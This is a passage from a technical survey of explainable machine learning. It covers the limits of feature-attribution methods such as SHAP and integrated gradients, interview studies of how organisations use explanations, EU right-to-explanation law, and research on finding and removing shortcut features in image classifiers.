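The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

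The first assumption is that the baseline includes at least one value outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true, since the baseline is usually a black image or the whole training set. The second is that the set of possible models is varied enough to match any given behaviour near the input while changing freely elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

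With a single feature the argument takes a few lines. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare three models:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x,\, 2 - x), \qquad f_C(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

All three models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1. But a small increase in $x$ raises the score of $f_A$, lowers that of $f_B$ and leaves that of $f_C$ unchanged. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which of the three models it came from. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the other features can have their own functions without affecting this feature's attribution.

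The general result concerns any rule for answering a yes-or-no question from the attribution, such as "would raising this feature lower the score?" Across all the possible models,

$$\text{lowest true positive rate} \;\le\; \text{highest false positive rate}.$$

A person who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would achieve equality, with both rates at 50%. So a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature helps, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature. The second point matters for safety because a developer might decide that a watermark on an X-ray is harmless when its attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

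This result is stronger than that of Fokkema and colleagues because it applies at any input, not only those near a decision boundary. But it is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test examples per network, they used each method to judge whether raising a feature would help and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was near chance when the features were single pixels.

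The theorem has several limits. Linear models are too simple for it to apply, and most methods explain them correctly. The input gradient, if it exists, is reliable for questions about small enough changes. Users who know more about the model, such as that the score can only rise with income, can rule out functions like $f_B$. Complete attributions still divide up the difference in output from the baseline, by definition.

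A developer can also skip the explanation and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the score never changes faster than the feature does, and the developer wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the score by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance that $n$ random trials will detect this, and for one feature it comes to

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^n,$$

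or 92% after five trials, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, more than 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method suits a developer who already suspects a few particular features better than one who is searching a whole photograph.

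## How about thirty organisations used explanations

Companies began using explanation methods before researchers had agreed on how to test them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020, preprint 2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who used explanations and what for.

The researchers interviewed two groups. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells tools for explaining and monitoring models, led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The second group, about thirty people from about twenty organisations, described explanations already in use. Around half of these organisations were academic or non-profit, and most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI and with which three of the researchers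 were affiliated. About a third of the second group were executives and half were scientists or engineers. The rest were professors who talked about their consulting work for companies.

### What teams without explanations wanted

The data scientists in the first group described four needs, starting with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop and what data they should collect. One had a model with 60 features and suspected 5 might work equally well. The same person asked how to divide credit between correlated features, a question specialists still disagree about.

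Several people worried about monitoring, because the data a model receives can drift away from its training data. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, and wanted to combine that with feature attributions to see whether the drifting features were the ones that mattered to the model. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, a team that dismissed drift in features with low attributions could miss a real problem.

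The third need was transparency towards customers. One company wanted to give reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints. Organisations whose models made decisions about people also wanted explanations to comply with current or upcoming regulations.

The last use was auditing. Financial companies in the study had to audit every model internally before using it, under rules such as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of relying on models. The guidance covers whether the model is conceptually sound, how the company monitors it and how its predictions compare with what later happened. The data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was conceptually sound. They also wanted to check whether small changes to an input caused unexpectedly large changes in the output. An auditor can do this without an explanation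 method, by changing the input and running the model again.

### Who used explanations, and which kinds

In the second group, the most common users were the engineers and data scientists who built the models. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, came next. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common form of it. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, although some interviewees studied them in research. The paper lists eight uses:

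| What the model assesses | Explanation | Who reads it | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Smiles in video | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
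| Sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality engineers | Size of the change |
| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers | Distance to the counterfactual |
| Objects in uploaded images | Adversarial example | Quality engineers | Size of the change |

None of these readers is a borrower, patient or driver whose case the model decided. But three of the eight uses reached people outside engineering, so Bhatt and colleagues overstate the result in their conference slides when they call the consumers of explanations "almost exclusively ML engineers".

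All three uses relied on completeness, the property that attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients have this property by design, so a misleading explanation from either method would still pass a test for it. Loan officers and moderators act on individual cases, yet the explanations they saw had passed a weaker test than some explanations that only engineers saw.

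### Credit risk, driver videos and Medicare forms

Organisation A explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. Each institution's data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want, risk analysts stress-test it, and decision-makers check its outputs and decide whether to override them. Organisation A then computes Shapley values, which the risk analysts review before launch to see whether the model uses the same features a person would.

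Customer support staff can turn the values into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Such a figure sounds more definite than it is, because it depends on the attribution method. For the approved applicant in the earlier loan example, Shapley values would attribute 50% of the decision to income, and integrated gradients 67%. Organisation A did not yet show applicants the explanations, but hoped to eventually.

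Organisation A also tried LIME and found that its explanations often clashed with human intuition. That alone is a poor reason to reject a method, because it shows only that the explanations seem implausible, not that they are unfaithful to the model. If a model relies on something strange, a faithful explanation will look strange too. LIME's random sampling is a better reason to reject it, and Bhatt and colleagues cite research that traces LIME's fragility to this sampling.

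Organisation B analyses video of drivers' faces. When its model detects a smile, the engineers expect the heatmap to highlight the mouth. On very small datasets, heatmaps helped them work out why the model detected smiles that weren't there. They could also judge a sequence of heatmaps for one video, but they had 100 million frames, and viewing a heatmap for each at one per second without a break would take more than three years.

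The engineers couldn't average the heatmaps either, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a steering wheel in another. Averaging works for a table because a column such as "income" means the same thing in every row. The engineers considered sorting the heatmaps into clusters, but a person would still have had to work out what each cluster showed.

The heatmaps did expose one shortcut. Organisation B had trained a detector for raised cheeks on the same videos, with different labels, and the heatmaps showed that the detector relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth predicted the label well enough. The organisation combined black-box and readable models in its drowsiness detector. Separate deep networks detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combines these signs into a prediction, so engineers can see which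 sign mattered.

Organisation C checks applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and uses counterfactual explanations to show how to correct an error. It started with a slow search method and made it faster. To avoid impossible suggestions, the organisation guides the search with the training data and lets domain experts set constraints. The search is not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. The organisation also built single scores for explainability, fairness and robustness at clients' request.

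The robustness score is the average distance from an application to its counterfactual, scaled so that engineers can compare models. A high score means small changes rarely alter the outcome, which is good for security, but a rejected applicant would also have to change more to get a different result.

### Moderating content and pricing insurance

Organisations D and E used the search for adversarial examples to test their own models. Organisation D detects adult and violent images that people upload to public platforms. For each of $n$ test images $x_i$, its quality engineers search for the closest altered image $x_i^*$ that the model no longer detects. The model's robustness is the average distance,

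$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i^* - x_i \rVert_2,$$

and the engineers use it to compare candidate models and successive versions. A weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. Organisation D also noticed that its more robust models had more convincing gradient heatmaps, which agreed with research at the time.

Organisation E labels forum posts as positive or negative. Its engineers rank the words in a post by the gradient of the model's output and change the highest-ranked words first, to find out how few changes will flip the label. This also tests the explanation immediately, because if changing the top words has no effect, the ranking was wrong about which words mattered.

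Organisation F wanted to show car insurance customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, which more than half of the organisations preferred for tracing a prediction to training data, though only one had deployed them. The computation was too slow to use with customers. When Organisation F let it finish anyway, many of the most influential drivers were outliers that ranked high for every customer, because an example that the model fits badly has a large influence on any prediction. Customers who expected to see drivers similar to themselves would have seen these outliers instead.

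### Why customers did not see the explanations

Some of the obstacles were technical. Influence functions were slow, and organisations struggled to find counterfactuals that were possible in real life. Many tools simply returned the nearest training example with a different outcome. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since explanations can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data.

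The organisations also had no independent way to tell whether an explanation was right. They generally treated domain experts' judgement as correct, and some had an expert check explanations before users saw them. Explanations often differed from what the experts expected, partly because the models had picked up accidental correlations. When that happens, the explanation may be accurate and the model at fault. Engineers can use such an explanation to fix the model, but a company has a reason to keep it internal because customers could use it to complain.

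Many organisations had not decided what explanations were for. One research scientist said that managers strongly promoted explainability, and in some places it became a box to tick. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose three steps:

1. Identify who will read the explanation.
2. Ask each kind of reader what they would need to know to understand, trust or contest a prediction.
3. Establish what the reader will do with the answer. Some will read it once, as a check or a reason for a decision, while others will give feedback that changes the model.

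The organisation should then consult the same readers again. The order makes sense because someone contesting a loan decision needs a different explanation from someone fixing the model. But the study doesn't report any organisation trying the procedure, and the procedure doesn't cover cases where readers want something no method can reliably provide.

### How far to trust the interviews

Fifty interviews are enough to find out what kinds of problems exist. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) cites research finding that similar studies often stop turning up new themes after 9 to 17 interviews. But fifty are too few to show how common a problem is, especially in a sample drawn mostly from one non-profit's members. Those members were probably more interested in explanations than most companies, so if they rarely showed explanations to customers, other companies probably did so no more often.

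Some of the evidence also came from people with a stake in the methods. A company that sells explainability led the interviews, and one question to the first group was whether explainability would help with their problems. Organisation C's method came from a paper by two of the study's researchers, Sharma and Ghosh. The reports of usefulness were not tested either. Organisation B's engineers found heatmaps helpful, but nobody counted the errors they found or checked whether they would have found them anyway.

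For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies. They found the interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, so their sample isn't representative either. They divide the people involved into builders, who develop the model; breakers, such as domain experts and auditors, who look for faults in it; and consumers, who use its output. Many of the consumers worked for the same company as the builders. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because a company can have many users of explanations without showing any to the public.

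Hong and colleagues also found that much of the work happened outside explanation methods. At one bank, data scientists and compliance staff wrote a document about a model's purpose and likely effects before building it. Once a model was running, faults could also come from outside it. One interviewee described integrating a model with settings left over from the previous time, then not being able to tell whether the model or the surrounding software was to blame. A heatmap or a list of Shapley values would be little help in such a case, because it describes only what the model did with the input it received.

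Interviewees were generally uneasy about LIME and SHAP. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed, and said SHAP was consistent but not necessarily good enough. Another found the top-ranked features banal and learned more from the fifth or sixth. That part of a ranking calls for particular caution, since methods often rank the same features differently. Still, a data scientist who worked on intensive care doubted that doctors would ever use a model without an explanation.

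### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Later studies describe many of the same difficulties. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in industry and five university researchers who worked on explaining language-processing models. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven LIME and six gradient methods. Only four of the fifteen thought the methods were sufficient for their purposes.

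The organisations' complaints included slow computation, poorly maintained software and the lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations. Large language models were too big for the usual methods. Limited knowledge of the subject was another obstacle. For example, an engineer reading an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text may not know enough medicine to tell whether the highlighted words make sense.

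Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations, of whom 24 worked at universities and only 6 in industry. Feature attribution was again the most common kind, with 24 users, but they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular and 10 because rigorous research supported it. This fits a remark in the 2020 slides that SHAP was popular only because it was convenient.

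The survey also asked how people had checked their explanations. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and 4 ran a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Comparison with expert knowledge was still the most common test, and it had the same weakness as at Organisation A.

Even so, 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the dissatisfaction that Dhaini and colleagues found, because the questions were different and a method can help with a task but still fall short of what someone needs. The result is also in tension with the paper's own opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and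 that earlier research found that some people were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

They blame the slow progress partly on what researchers choose to work on. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as including a user study. In a check of 25 answers, 88% matched their own judgement. The wider field of responsible AI has a similar gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, finds that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but few of these fit a specific product, industry or workflow.

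### Explanations for people outside the organisation

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop that some of the same researchers held in 2020 on the readers their interviews had found missing. The 33 participants came from five countries and included 15 model developers, 9 policymakers and 6 legal experts. The workshop produced examples and opinions rather than measurements.

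One example was a tool that explains why it rejected people's applications to rent a flat. Participants expected brokers and experienced applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, while people who already struggled to find housing would keep being rejected. In another example, a model predicts a patient's health risk, and the explanation attributes the prediction mainly to weight. The patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which isn't one of the model's inputs, so the model now underestimates the risk. The explanation described the model correctly but was incomplete as medical advice.

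The law gives some outsiders a right to an explanation. The main European Union ruling on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, describes a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer had a good credit score. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved.

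The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Rudin had pointed out that the GDPR might not require explanations to be faithful, but the word "actually" suggests that it does. It is less clear whether a LIME or SHAP explanation would satisfy the Court, since each gives a simplified account of what the model did.

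The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the rejected applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.1 could learn that another 0.3 in savings would have been enough. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

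Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and that significantly harm a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule concerns fully automated decisions.

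It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, according to the law firm Cooley, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which implies that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027.

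### When the two sides want different things

A right to an explanation is useful only if the explanation is good. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), participants wrote explanations of a model that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and had to follow a policy on what to include. To explain individual predictions, 85% used LIME or a related tool called Anchor to highlight regions of the image. Most of the explanations did not meet the policy's requirements, although participants tended to claim they did.

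The experts who assessed explanations against the GDPR in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) had mixed opinions of SHAP plots. Comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two participants thought the plots could mislead. Some still considered them partly suitable for challenging a decision, because they show a customer what to ask further questions about.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. When an engineer debugs a model, both the engineer and whoever supplies the explanation want to know the truth about it. But a bank and a rejected applicant have opposed interests, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank. This conflict matters more because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous, as the differing results for the loan example showed,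 so the applicant cannot demand a single correct one. An applicant who receives only one explanation cannot tell whether it is a fair account, so it is weak evidence that the decision was justified. The workshop paper by Bhatt and colleagues also warns that explanations can mislead people by accident or on purpose. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting the law's aims and that other mechanisms would often work better.

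The argument is strongest when the recipient sees only the explanation. It largely does not apply to the engineers in the interview study, who can run the model and test what an explanation suggests. It is also weaker for the kind of statement that the Court of Justice proposed, because anyone with access to the model can check whether another 0.3 in savings would have led to approval. The applicant usually lacks that access, but an independent auditor or a court could obtain it.

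## Finding and removing shortcuts with heatmaps

Developers can edit the part of an input that an explanation highlights and run the model again, which a rejected loan applicant usually cannot do. Researchers have exposed several shortcuts this way in models that did well on standard tests. They often call a model that relies on such a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioners' facial expressions and failed when he could not see their faces.

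### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network that had already learned from ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in each area of a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. On horses the two were almost equally good, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. (Average precision is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that don't.)

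The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same online collection of horse photographs, had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

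The researchers edited the pictures to confirm that the tag mattered. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show the model's output both with and without the tag, but the heatmap showed the researchers which edits to try.

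Ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut because the test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures, so the tag predicted the label in both. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network avoided the shortcut partly because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses and zebras look like.

Other cases were less clear-cut. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Unlike a source tag, water is related to boats, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on where the developer plans to use the model.

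### Sorting heatmaps automatically

Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every image in a large dataset, as the company with 100 million video frames found. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to look at only a few groups.

1. It computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid.
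3. It links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. It works out how many well-separated groups the links form.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model's strategy makes sense.

The fourth step uses a table $W$, in which an entry is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 if they are not. If $D$ is a diagonal table that lists each heatmap's number of links, the method computes the eigenvalues of

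$$L = D - W.$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Take four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. (The experiments used a rescaled version of $L$.)

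SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on horse pictures: detecting a horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, or hurdles and other riding equipment. Grouping the photographs instead of their heatmaps did not isolate the tagged ones, because photographs cluster by scene and colour. The heatmaps therefore added information, although the researchers already knew about the tag when they ran the test.

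The aeroplane class was a better test of SpRAy, because there it revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

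SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it should work best for cues that appear in roughly the same place each time. A person also has to interpret the groups, and a highlighted location can be ambiguous. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a person's teeth as evidence for the class "young adult". The model might be responding to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile.

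### COVID-19 models that failed at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the models had learned.

The usual training data made shortcuts easy to learn. One typical collection combined 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19, all from a single American hospital, with 408 X-rays of patients with it, from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers also built a second collection using X-rays from one region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer such differences.

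They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The models reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the collection used for training, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other collection, so the Spanish data did not solve the problem. The same drop appeared with simpler models and in a test that counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

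The researchers then used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters, they swapped them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the model did not rely on the letters alone. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's probability as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's probability as much.

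They also trained generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often also changed the side markers and image borders. The altered images reliably fooled the original classifiers.

In this study, the first sign of a problem was the drop in performance at other hospitals, which can be measured without an explanation method. Averaging all the X-rays from each source also made the different side markers visible. The heatmaps helped to identify which differences the models used. They could also matter when a model does well in an outside test, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. For example, DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both collections. If either is related to COVID-19 in both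 places, a model can use it and still pass the outside test. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. This is a plausible estimate, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that work in both places.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A source tag is easy to recognise as irrelevant once a heatmap highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder case, where an engineer receives a finished model without knowing whether it relies on a shortcut or what that shortcut might be.

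They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the right answer. They used X-rays of knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which the model sorted into five age groups. In each experiment they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. They then applied the same change to images that the trained model had assigned to other classes. If the model reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted cue, they counted it as flawed. They counted a model as sound if, for every cue and class, it reassigned fewer than 10% of the images to that class.

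They tested four kinds of heatmap (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), as well as TCAV and influence functions. To score a heatmap, they measured its structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that marked only the planted cue. The scores for images that contained the tag were as follows:

| Heatmap | Hands, flawed model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
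|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag for both the flawed models and the sound models, which did not use it. For dogs, the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model was sound. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a good model, so Lapuschkin et al. and DeGrave et al. were right to edit the images before drawing conclusions.

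Blur was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays with blurred backgrounds, none of the four methods scored above 0.21, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but it cannot show that sharpness is the reason.

The researchers simulated an unknown shortcut by explaining only images without the planted cue. For hand X-rays and the tag, three of the methods produced heatmaps with a similarity (SSIM) of 0.35 to 0.39 between flawed and sound models. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75, so its heatmaps looked much the same for both. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert the engineer. On their own scale, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the other three methods' heatmaps did differ. Binder and colleagues pointed out that noisy heatmaps also tend to get low SSIM scores whatever the model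 has learned. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations of flawed and sound models, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Still, an engineer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and a difference between heatmaps does not reveal its cause.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, the scores did not show that anything was wrong. The automated version, ACE, does not reliably solve this problem, although it had picked out basketball jerseys without anyone specifying them as a concept. It begins by cutting images into segments, and this step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes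 or blur.

Influence functions could be misleading. For a flawed model, the most influential training examples more often belonged to the same class as the image being explained. This happened because the images shared the planted cue, but a developer would usually take it as a good sign.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

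| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the flawed model below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judge the explanations ineffective when the shortcut is unknown, which is a little too harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV. Without a warning, people who saw either method rated the flawed model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, a statistically significant difference. These explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so professional developers might do better.

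These results are consistent with the horse case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had the whole dataset, including the tagged images, while the engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' test saw only images without the cue. A developer with access to the training data is in a much better position to find a shortcut than a hospital that buys a finished model. But access to the data would not make blur easier to see in a heatmap.

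For cues like blur, a detector that uses no explanations may work better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains models that each detect one kind of cue, such as a difference in image sharpness. If such a detector can tell the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection put together by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated. Someone still has to think of each cue in advance, and the method shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a particular model uses it.

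### Penalising the wrong reasons

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can try to train the model not to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty on the explanation to the quantity that training minimises:

$$E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

The first term, $E$, pushes the model towards right answers. It is the usual error,

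$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk}.$$

For each training example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$. The term is small when the correct class gets a high probability.

The second term, $R$, penalises wrong reasons:

$$R = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2.$$

Here $A$ is a mask that people supply, with $A_{nd}$ equal to 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The slope $g_{nd}$ is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities over the classes changes with that feature. With $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, the setting in most of the experiments, a slope of 0.03 at one marked pixel adds 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the loss, as much as giving the correct class a probability of only 41%. The penalty applies only to irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the slopes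 for relevant ones should be.

The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, so a 3 always had a lighter square than a 7. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but 55% on the test images. With a mask over the square in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reaches on plain digits.

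Making a mask for every image can take a lot of work, but fewer masks may be enough. On a simpler task with tiny coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training data, to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some images with masks.

Developers normally choose settings like $\lambda_1$ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score better. The researchers recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large.

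They also proposed a version that needs no masks. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, and trains another model to find a different rule. After several rounds, an expert picks the model whose reasons make the most sense. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached normal accuracy. In later rounds, however, some models went back to using the square, so the method still needs someone who can recognise a bad reason.

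The penalty also acts only on examples where a small change in the input still changes the score. The approved loan applicant's score has hit its cap, so a penalty on the gradient for income would be zero, even though income alone is enough for approval.

### Coloured patches on skin-lesion images

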